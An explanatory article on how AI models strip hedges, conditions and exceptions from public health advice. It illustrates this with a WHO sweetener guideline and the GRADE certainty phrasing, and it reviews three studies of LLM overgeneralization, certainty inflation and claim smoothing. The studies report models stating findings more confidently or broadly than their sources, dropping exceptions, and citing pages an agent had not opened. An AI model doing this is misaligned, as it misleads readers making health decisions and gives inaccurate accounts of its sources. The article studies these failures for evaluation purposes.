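# Loss of hedges and qualifiers when AI models paraphrase public health advice

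## What hedges and conditions do in public health advice

Public health advice is guidance that governments, international bodies and professional societies give to large groups of people on matters such as diet, medicines, vaccines and screening. The evidence is rarely complete and one instruction rarely suits everybody, so the writers choose words that show how sure they are, how firmly they recommend an action and who the advice is for. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "probably" or "suggests", that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. A condition limits advice to certain people, doses, times or circumstances, and exceptions count as conditions too. The term "qualifier" covers hedges, conditions and explicit statements about the strength of the evidence or recommendation.

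The large language models behind chatbots and AI search summaries now restate this advice for the public, and they often drop its qualifiers or replace them with stronger words. Researchers and health communicators disagree about how serious that is. Some hold that models systematically strengthen whatever they restate, while others think the exaggeration starts with human writers, well before a model processes the text. There is also a reasonable case that plainer, less hedged wording serves readers well. All of these positions depend on what qualifiers do for readers, and one guideline illustrates most of their functions.

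### The sweetener guideline

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Use of non-sugar sweeteners* (2023) covers sweeteners such as aspartame, sucralose, saccharin and stevia. In a one-sentence recommendation, WHO "suggests" that people not use them to control their weight or to lower their risk of noncommunicable diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. WHO labels this a "conditional recommendation", and the rationale below it describes "evidence of low certainty overall". The remarks further down say that the recommendation "does not apply to individuals with existing diabetes".

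Each qualifier has its own reason. In randomized trials, most of which lasted three months or less, people who used sweeteners ended up slightly lighter than people who consumed sugar, but sweeteners made no difference to weight when compared with water or a placebo. Observational studies that followed adults for 13 years on average found more type 2 diabetes, cardiovascular disease and deaths among people who used more sweeteners. Sweeteners may do harm, or people already heading for diabetes may switch to diet drinks because of it, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. WHO cited possible reverse causation as part of its reason for making the recommendation conditional. The recommendation excepts people with diabetes because managing the disease was outside the guideline's scope, not because the findings were in doubt, and the reviewers left out studies conducted only in people who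 had it.

Now take an invented one-line paraphrase:

> Don't use non-sugar sweeteners to control your weight: they raise the risk of type 2 diabetes, heart disease and early death.

Every topic in that line comes from the guideline, but the line omits all three qualifiers. Readers would conclude that WHO established that sweeteners cause these diseases, when it found only a statistical association and rated the evidence for it low or very low. They would also take "don't" as settled advice for everyone, although WHO chose the weaker of its two grades of recommendation.

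Losing the exception could do the most direct harm. WHO notes that people with diabetes often hear that sweeteners will help them control their blood glucose. A person with diabetes who read the paraphrase might give up saccharin and go back to sugar, following advice that WHO never meant for them. The exception means that WHO did not examine the question for people with diabetes, not that it endorses sweeteners for them. WHO adds that they can also cut down on sugar without sweeteners.

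Human editors make milder changes of the same sort. The American College of Physicians (ACP), a US doctors' society, covered the guideline on its diabetes pages in *Nonsugar sweeteners should not be used for weight loss, WHO guideline states* (2023). The headline replaced the guideline's "suggests" with "should not", but the article's text included both the conditional label and the low certainty within two sentences, so only people who stopped at the headline missed them.

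### Five kinds of qualifier

The three losses in the invented paraphrase belong to three different kinds of qualifier, and guidelines regularly carry two more.

Certainty wording shows readers how far to trust a finding. It can be a hedge inside the sentence ("may", "probably", "potential") or a formal rating beside it ("low certainty evidence").

The wording of a recommendation shows how firmly its authors support an action. "Recommends" is firmer than "suggests", and "should" is firmer than "consider". These words express a judgment about what to do, which is more than a claim about what is true.

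Conditions and exceptions set the scope of public health advice. The sweetener guideline has several besides its exception for people with diabetes. It concerns sweeteners used for weight control or disease prevention, so it does not cover the small amounts in medicines and toothpaste. It also leaves out sugar alcohols, which many shoppers would count as sugar substitutes. A paraphrase that replaced "non-sugar sweeteners" with "sugar substitutes" would widen the advice even if it kept every hedge.

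Size of effect is easy to lose because a sentence reads well without it. "Reduces hip fractures" and "reduces hip fractures slightly" are both grammatical, and the shorter one is punchier. Numbers can mislead as well, if they are relative only. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give the case of a treatment with a risk ratio of 0.84 for hip fracture, a 16% relative reduction. The absolute benefit is the baseline risk multiplied by one minus the risk ratio:

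- At a baseline of 20 fractures per 1,000 older adults a year, 20 × 0.16 is about 3 fewer fractures per 1,000.
- At a baseline of 200 per 1,000, 200 × 0.16 is 32 fewer per 1,000.

Most people would call the one benefit small and the other moderate to large. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, explains in its handbook for review authors that reviewers pool relative effects because these tend to stay fairly constant from one population to another. The absolute benefit then depends on the reader's baseline risk, so the problem keeps coming up. "Cuts the risk by 16%" is accurate, but without a baseline, readers can't tell whether their own benefit is small or large.

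Advice also has a source and a date. "WHO suggests" attributes the advice to a body that readers can look up and weigh. The date matters because guidance ages, sometimes quickly. A footnote in the sweetener guideline lists two evaluations of aspartame scheduled for June and early July 2023, one on whether it can cause cancer and the other on its safe intake. Readers of an undated paraphrase can't tell that the guideline came before both.

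### How GRADE rates evidence and recommendations

WHO takes the terms "low certainty" and "conditional" from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a rating system that more than 110 guideline organizations have endorsed, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

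The evidence comes first. Reviewers gather all the studies that bear on one outcome, say heart attacks, and give that body of evidence one of four ratings: high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then look for five problems:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, where the studies disagree with one another
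- indirectness, where they tested different people, comparisons or outcomes from the ones in question
- imprecision, where there were too few participants or events to pin the effect down
- publication bias, where unfavorable studies may have stayed in the drawer

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that each problem can lower the rating of the evidence by one or two levels. The rating can also rise, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The starting ratings alone explain much of the sweetener guideline, because its findings on long-term disease came from observational studies, which start at "low" and can easily drop further.

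Next the guideline panel, the experts who write the recommendations, uses its judgment to choose one overall rating across the outcomes that are critical to the decision. The GRADE Handbook gives the example of statins for people at high risk of heart disease. The evidence was of high quality for heart attacks, strokes and side effects, but only moderate for deaths from coronary disease. The overall rating can still be high, because the reduction in heart attacks and strokes is reason enough for most people to take the drug, whatever its exact effect on deaths, as long as it is very unlikely to increase them.

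The panel then turns to the recommendation. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, define its strength as how confident one can be that an action will do more good than harm, counting costs and inconvenience among the harms. Strength depends partly on the certainty of evidence. WHO's account of its methods also lists the balance of benefits and harms, the values people attach to the outcomes, and the resources the action would need. The recommendation is rated either "strong" or "weak", though many organizations, including WHO, say "conditional" instead of "weak".

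A panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all informed people would choose the action. Andrews and colleagues give the example of folate in pregnancy, which prevents a catastrophic birth defect, costs little and has no proven adverse effects. A conditional recommendation means that the panel believes most informed people would choose the action but a substantial number would not. Their example is chemotherapy for early breast cancer, which some women decline because they don't think a small possible gain in survival justifies the side effects. These women understand the evidence but weigh it differently, and the conditional label is meant to allow for their choice. Policy makers can usually adopt a strong recommendation as it stands, but they should debate a conditional one first.

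### Strong advice on weak evidence

A recommendation's strength depends on more than the certainty of the evidence, so the two don't always match. But in *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and that low certainty should lead to conditional recommendations "under all but special circumstances".

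The GRADE Handbook describes five such circumstances. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The clearest is a life-threatening illness with no better treatment available. WHO strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for patients with avian influenza based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because the disease killed so many patients and no effective alternative existed. A panel may also advise strongly against something with doubtful benefit and well-established harm or cost, such as head-to-toe scans to screen for cancer. The other cases involve two treatments that seem equally beneficial when one is clearly less harmful, two that are known to be equally beneficial when one may be harmful, and a modest benefit weighed against a possible catastrophic harm.

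These exceptions are common. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight Irish national guidelines containing 202 recommendations graded this way. Of the 151 strong recommendations, 96 were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are hard to run, so the share is probably higher than in everyday advice on diet or exercise. But Chong and colleagues also cite an analysis of WHO recommendations from 2007 to 2012 in which more than half of the strong ones were based on low or very low certainty evidence. Conversely, 12 of the 51 conditional recommendations in the Irish guidelines had moderate or high certainty evidence.

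Readers can't work out the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation, or the reverse, so a paraphrase that keeps only one rating can lead them to guess the other wrongly. "Experts strongly recommend", for example, sounds like "the evidence is strong". Andrews and colleagues report that guideline panels worried that readers would take a "weak recommendation" to mean weak evidence or would feel free to ignore it. GRADE therefore offers "conditional", "discretionary" and "qualified" as alternatives to "weak".

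The verb "suggest" adds to the confusion because it can describe either the strength of a recommendation or the certainty of evidence. In a recommendation, "we suggest" signals that the advice is conditional. In a statement of findings, "the evidence suggests" signals low certainty. In the sweetener guideline, WHO "suggests" that people avoid the products for weight control, and elsewhere limited evidence "suggests" a link with preterm birth. A writer who treats the two uses as the same hedge, or as a habit of style, will misreport one of them.

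### The standard phrases

The GRADE group has tried to fix the meaning of such words. Santesso and colleagues ran workshops with about 80 people and surveyed 110 producers and users of systematic reviews, then published a set of sentence templates. The writer picks a row for the certainty of the evidence and a column for the size of the effect. In slightly shortened form, for a treatment that lowers some risk:

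| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
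| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". The scheme is still in use. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues, 2026) lists the same four levels of phrasing as the standard for its review.

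The top row of the table has no hedge because, under this convention, a bare verb signals high certainty. An editor who cuts "may" from "may reduce" raises the claim two levels, from low certainty to high, and one who changes "may" to "likely" raises it one level. Removing a qualifier can also change the stated size of an effect. Santesso and colleagues give "probably reduces the risk of hip fractures slightly" as the right summary of one review of hip protectors, the padded garments that some older people wear in case of a fall. Without "probably" and "slightly", the sentence claims high certainty and a moderate effect.

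These meanings are a convention, and even specialists did not fully agree on them. In the survey, 57% of respondents found "suggests" unacceptable as a marker of low certainty, and some objected that "may" could equally mean "may or may not". Both words stayed in the final list. Members of the public who have never seen the table cannot be expected to read "may" as "low certainty", and how they do interpret such words is a question for experiments. But guideline writers chose "may" over "probably" to mark a difference in certainty, and once a paraphrase merges the two, even an expert reader cannot recover that difference from the paraphrase.

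### Ways of losing a qualifier

A rewrite can lose a qualifier in at least five ways. The examples below compare a condensed version of the sweetener guideline with invented rewrites of it.

| Change | In the guideline | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | potential undesirable effects from long-term use | undesirable effects from long-term use |
| Replacement by a stronger word | WHO suggests not using sweeteners for weight control | WHO warns against using sweeteners for weight control |
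| Past tense to generic | in short-term trials, sweetener users had lower body weight | sweeteners lower body weight |
| Description to instruction | heavier users had a higher risk of type 2 diabetes | avoid sweeteners to prevent diabetes |
| Omission of a whole claim | the advice does not apply to people with existing diabetes | (nothing) |

Deletion and replacement mostly produce certainty inflation, in which the rewrite states a claim more confidently than its source. Replacement can also turn a conditional recommendation into a firm one, as it did in ACP's headline.

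The shift to a generic is less conspicuous. A generic is an unquantified present-tense claim about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". The past tense in a research summary limits a result to the people studied and the period in which they were studied. "Sweeteners lower body weight" removes that limit. It omits the three-month period and the comparison with sugar, without which the trials found no effect. This is overgeneralization, which means applying a finding to more people or situations than its source does. The resulting claim need not favor the guideline's own conclusion. The same guideline can yield "sweeteners lower body weight" from the trials and "sweeteners cause weight gain" from the observational studies, both stated confidently, although it supports neither claim.

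Rewriting a description as an instruction adds a recommendation that the source may never have made. The finding on diabetes was an association. Turning it into "avoid sweeteners" requires judging that the association is causal and that the benefits of avoidance outweigh its downsides. Under GRADE, a panel makes those judgments, and in this case the panel made only a conditional recommendation.

Omission is the hardest of the five to spot. A summary that reproduced only WHO's recommendation, word for word with its hedge and label, would contain no false sentence. It would still mislead readers with diabetes, because the exception for them is in a different part of the guideline. Comparing each line of the summary with the matching line of the source would not reveal the omission. A checker also has to consider what else in the guideline a given reader needs.

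These changes can also occur together. The invented paraphrase about sweeteners made four of them in one line. It changed "suggests" to "don't", deleted "potential", restated the observational findings as a generic claim, and left out the exception.

### Where models restate advice

People see these rewrites in chatbot answers to health questions and in the AI summaries that search engines place above their links. Agencies and publishers can also use models to draft leaflets and plain language summaries (short accounts of a review or guideline for the general public). A human editor at least has a chance to compare these drafts with their sources.

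In *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, Cochrane's chief executive, Soares-Weiser, cites a UK poll of 2,000 people in which one in seven said they used AI chatbots for health advice instead of seeing their GP. She adds that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain language summaries through AI-assisted platforms, and that many never click through to the original. Those readers will see an exception in the remarks section only if the model includes it.

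## The view that models make health claims stronger than their sources

Critics of AI summaries hold that errors in these summaries mostly make claims broader and more confident, whereas random errors would weaken claims about as often as they strengthened them. If the critics are right, reading a second or third AI summary won't correct the first, because all the summaries will tend to overstate the claims.

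Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this tendency. They cover summaries of medical research, paraphrases of single sentences, and long reports that AI systems write from web sources.

### Broader conclusions in research summaries

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most of the summaries covered 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The BMJ*, and half from science and psychology journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length reports of clinical studies. Peters and Chin-Yee chose four of the models in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025.

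They checked each text's conclusions for three features, each of which extends a claim beyond the people and period a study covered.

One way models strengthen a claim is by turning a specific finding into a generic statement. An abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the weekly dosing, the 26-week period, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index.

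Changing a finding to the present tense can also make it sound stronger. One study found that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This wording also turns an association into a cause, as the invented sweetener paraphrase did. Other changes of tense were much milder. An abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest it "does not" significantly increase them.

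Models can also turn a finding into advice. According to one abstract, the results supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients, particularly men.

A text counted as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of these features, and as "restricted" if they had none. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them independently, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Peters and Chin-Yee used the source as the standard and did not ask whether the evidence justified a broader claim. It is debatable whether every generic should count as an error.

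These are the results for the 100 medical abstracts when the models received a plain request to summarize:

| Text | Share with a generalized conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% |

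Peters and Chin-Yee also report the gaps as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rise from 20% to 65% roughly triples the chance but raises the odds about sevenfold, from 0.25 to about 1.9. After adjusting for prompts and settings, they put the odds ratio at 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3. ChatGPT-4o generalized about three times as often as the original abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3 about four and a half times as often.

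GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from their sources, but only Claude 2 matched them in the raw figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized twice as often as its sources, and only one percentage point less often than ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee list among the models that overgeneralized. ChatGPT-4.5's result (p = 0.047) also misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set for this analysis. The models in the middle of the table are therefore hard to divide into good and bad, although those at either end are clear.

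The coders also recorded summaries that were narrower than their sources, so the same data show the direction of the errors. On the medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed 2, a split too uneven to come from random errors. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 and narrowed 3. Claude 2 was the exception, narrowing 13 and broadening 10 of the full set of 200 abstracts.

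Peters and Chin-Yee counted each kind of shift separately for the older models, and the three were not equally common. GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 of 200 summaries and a present-tense claim in 41, but turned a description into advice in only 5. It turned advice into description about as often. The study gives health readers little reason to fear that models will invent recommendations, but it does show that models state findings too broadly. It is not known why models favor generics, though *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that they overrate the credibility of such claims.

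### The comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether human writers overgeneralize as much as models do, since the problem would matter less if they did. They compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other clinicians. The publication had covered all 100 of the full-length clinical reports, so every article had a human summary for comparison.

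The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the model summaries as for the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This ratio is an average, and the models varied widely. The regression results imply a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek.

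This is good evidence that the models add exaggeration of their own. Peters says in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* (2025) that many of the original texts contained no problematic generalizations, but the models' summaries of them did. The comparison is narrow, however. It included no version of Claude, the model family that stayed closest to its sources when summarizing abstracts. Its human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, so they had less reason to oversell a finding than a university press office has. The comparison shows that three widely used models did worse than careful experts, but not how they compare with the people who usually write health news.

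### Stronger wording in single sentences

Counting generalized conclusions does not detect the loss of a hedge such as "may", which is one of the simplest changes a summary can make. Suppose an abstract says a drug "may reduce" strokes and the summary says it "reduces" them. Both are present-tense generics, so both count as generalized and the comparison shows no change, even though the claim has gone from low certainty to high under the GRADE phrasing. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims in their sample often still contained a "may" or a "suggests", so a summary can also broaden a claim without dropping its hedge.

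Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly. They assume that every text expresses some degree of certainty, c, between 0 and 1, and define the change in a rewrite as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than its source (certainty inflation), and a negative δ means that it sounds less certain (deflation). Their main measure, "certainty distortion", is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. It counts both inflation and deflation, so a distortion rate of 50% does not mean that half of the rewrites sound more certain than their sources.

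No one can measure c directly from a sentence, so Belem and colleagues estimated δ by comparing texts in pairs. They gave the source and the rewrite, without labels, to another model, GPT-5.4 mini, and asked which one stated its main finding more confidently. It could answer that one text was clearly more confident, slightly more confident, or that there was no clear difference. They asked twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time, and recorded no shift if the two answers picked different texts.

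To check this judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. People agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), which suggests that how certain a statement sounds depends partly on the reader. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. In an earlier trial with pairs designed to differ in certainty, a version of the judge detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. But on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4, so some of the shifts it reports are probably noise.

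The sources were 397 single-sentence research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models rewrote them. Each paraphrased the research findings and also rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might, then paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. This is how often certainty shifted, in either direction:

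| Model | Research, paraphrase | Research, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these shifts are small. When Belem and colleagues counted only cases where the judge rated one text "clearly" more confident, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%, so the 75% figure is best cited together with the 16%. A small shift can still matter in a text where "may" and "probably" have fixed meanings, but most readers would not call it a misquotation.

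Claude Haiku 4.5 made a larger change when it paraphrased a paper on antibiotic prescribing. The paper said that the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" a significant factor in doctors' decisions. In the paraphrase, the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

### Which way certainty moves

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, a much weaker tendency than Peters and Chin-Yee found for scope. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions on research findings, where they raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama 3.3 raised certainty only 0.6 times as often as it lowered it.

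Whether Llama is an exception depends on the judge used to score the paraphrases. Belem and colleagues repeated the scoring with an older classifier, which they consider less sensitive to increases in certainty. It detected fewer shifts overall, but nearly all those in the X-ray paraphrases were toward greater certainty, including Llama's (11.8% of sentences became more certain and 1.2% less certain).

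Some strengthening is to be expected because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative, just as a flat assertion has little room to become firmer. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equally large groups of the least and most certain source sentences. With research findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain sentences and weakened 20–50% of the most certain ones. With X-ray sentences, the figures were 25–30% and under 16%. The sentences' initial certainty thus does not fully explain the models' tendency to strengthen claims. This matters for public health advice because its deliberately hedged sentences about weak evidence resemble those that models strengthened most often.

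Larger models did not reliably do better. On news rewriting, Claude improved with size, with the share of shifted sentences falling from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted somewhat fewer sentences than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but inflated just as many, about half. The full-size GPT-5.4 fits the critics' view least well. It shifted 46.1% of the sentences, slightly more than the nano version, but it inflated only 15.1% and made about 31% less certain. On the X-ray paraphrases, the same model inflated 16.2% and deflated under 3%. A single model can lean in different directions on different kinds of text, so a claim that "models exaggerate" needs to specify which models and which task.

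Belem and colleagues used the same judge to assess sentences that journalists had published about the research findings. Certainty had shifted in 23.9% of them, about half the rate of the best model in the main comparison and a third of the rate of the worst. They rightly treat this only as a check on magnitude, because the journalists could draw on whole papers and were not asked to rewrite a single sentence. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the *Journal Watch* comparison.

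Most people ask models to rewrite passages longer than a single sentence. When the five models paraphrased or summarized 500 complete abstracts, certainty shifted in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, well below the rates for single sentences. But the shifts leaned much more strongly toward greater certainty, with 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. In full X-ray reports, certainty shifted in only 2% to 5% of sentences. These figures are provisional because Belem and colleagues have not yet checked the document-level scoring against human ratings.

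### Paraphrases of paraphrases

A model often paraphrases text that another model has already rewritten. If a health agency uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet, and a search engine then summarizes the leaflet, the wording has been rewritten twice before anyone reads the summary.

To simulate a longer chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total. The judge compared every version with the original. With research findings, nearly all of the change came in the first round.

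Of the X-ray sentences, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the inflated share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds, while the deflated share stayed roughly flat. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). The effusions "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in a still later one, though no single step looks like a serious error.

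Once the judge rated a version as more certain than the original, it rarely changed that rating in later rounds. That makes sense, because a model given only "are present" cannot tell that the radiologist was unsure. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the research findings, so they may have had more to lose, although Belem and colleagues did not test that explanation.

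Official guidance is closer to the X-ray reports in this respect, at least where the evidence is weak. But the experiment had one model rewrite its own output without access to the source. A search engine that retrieves the original guideline each time would avoid the accumulation.

### Firmer conclusions in AI research reports

Both studies described so far gave the model a text and asked for a shorter or plainer version. Many people now ask a question instead, and the system searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. To do this, it has to reconcile sources that disagree, as the trials and the observational studies in the sweetener guideline did.

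*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies how these agents handle mixed evidence. It calls a claim "smoothed" when it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Ordinary fact-checking tends to miss this because a checker who finds one cited source that agrees with the claim may never see another that limits it.

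Their scoring uses models at every stage and runs in five steps:

1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies them with their hedges and conditions intact.
2. Two separate passes go through the full text of every document that the report cites. One collects evidence for the claim, and the other looks for anything that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model lists the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss. For a claim that sweeteners help people lose weight, these might be the comparison with sugar, the comparison with water, and the length of the trials.
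4. It files each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, so that like stands next to like.
5. A judge, GPT-5, decides how much repair the claim would need to be faithful to that evidence.

The judge scores each claim from 1 to 5 by how much it needs to change. A claim that can stand as written scores 1, and one that needs an added caveat scores 2. A claim scores 3 if a material part, such as its scope or stated confidence, has to change, 4 if its conclusion must become narrower or openly mixed, and 5 if its conclusion must be replaced. The judge does not simply count the evidence on each side. One forecast about how companies will train AI models scored 2 because a caveat was enough to fix it, even though the two passes collected 61 supporting items and 77 limiting ones.

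Hedges count in a claim's favor. A few failures do not lower the rating of a claim that a treatment "usually" works, but one sound counterexample defeats a claim that it "always" works. The score is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a system chose the right qualifier.

Singha Roy and colleagues applied it to seven systems and about 5,700 claims, from questions in four collections. The largest collection has 65 questions, with these results:

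| System | No repair needed (1) | Material change needed (3–5) | Severe distortion (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.1% | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 18.1% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 12.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 1.6% | 93.4% | 35.3% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research systems, and the rest are commercial. Results were similar in the other three collections. In every collection, even the best system materially smoothed at least 22% of its claims, and Gemini Deep Research materially smoothed at least 85%.

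Outright fabrication was rare, and few claims scored 5. One that did concerned a way for hospitals to train a shared AI model without pooling their patient records. According to the report, the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem that hospitals' data differ, while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited documents supported only weaker versions of both claims. They showed that the method eases the problem and reduces data sharing, but that performance still drops the more the data differ and that attacks on privacy remain possible.

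Other smoothed claims stated a result without the setting it came from, which is the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. Still others joined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested. In health advice, a model might take one study in which a diet lowered blood pressure and another in which an exercise program did, and then claim that doing both gives the benefits of each.

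### How firm the scores are

The scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. Two of the researchers rated 73 claims by hand and gave identical scores to 58% of them. The judge matched one researcher on 56%, which is about as good as could be expected. But of the claims the judge marked as needing material change, the same researcher agreed on only 62%. If this holds for the whole set, a human reader would accept more than a third of the flagged claims.

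The human rater also found a smaller gap between systems than the AI judge did. On those 73 claims, the judge's average scores were 1.71 for Luna and 3.04 for Gemini, while the person's were 1.96 and 2.71. Gemini was still worst in the person's scores. It was also worst when Singha Roy and colleagues substituted judges from Google and Anthropic, even though those judges scored every system more harshly, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

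Another reason to be careful about the ranking is that the judge and the two best systems all come from OpenAI. In Belem and colleagues' study, an OpenAI model also did the judging, and another OpenAI model shifted certainty least on average. Both teams checked for favoritism. Belem and colleagues found the same pattern for the GPT models with their older classifier, and in the other team's check, judges from Google and Anthropic placed Luna ahead of DR Tulu and Gemini, the only other systems included. Favoritism probably does not explain the results, but it could affect their size.

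Smoothing also includes omissions that bad paraphrasing didn't cause. The scoring uses the full text of each cited document, but on the largest collection Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search snippets for the rest. Some of the missing conditions were therefore in text it had not retrieved. The effect on the report's reader is the same, since the citation suggests that the system has read the source.

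### Common ground, and the absence of official advice

The three studies used different texts, models and measures, and all found that most models often state claims more strongly than their sources do. Two also counted claims that were weaker than their sources and found fewer of them. Singha Roy and colleagues could not detect such claims because their scale measures only overstatement, so an overcautious claim would score 1. Their results show that overstatement is common in AI reports, but not whether it is more common than over-hedging.

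The studies differ on which company's models are most reliable. Claude stayed closest to its sources in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, and ChatGPT-4o was among the worst. In the two later studies, the GPT models did best, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked near the bottom on news rewriting. The models, tasks and measures all changed between studies, so advice to use one company's models for health summaries quickly goes out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that newer models did worse is also dated, since it concerns models from early 2025. The most recent systems in any of the three studies are GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

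None of the studies asked a model to restate official advice. Their sources were research papers, X-ray reports, and web documents mostly about AI and computing. Abstracts seldom carry a graded recommendation, so the studies did not test whether models keep the word "conditional" or change "suggests" to "recommends" when they summarize.

The studies also did little to test whether models drop exceptions. A summary of the sweetener guideline could omit the exception for people with diabetes and still count as "restricted" under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, if it used the past tense and referred only to specified groups. Belem and colleagues' main tests used single sentences, so they could not detect the loss of an exception stated in another paragraph. Singha Roy and colleagues' search for limiting evidence would be well suited to catching such omissions, but they have not applied it to health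 guidance.

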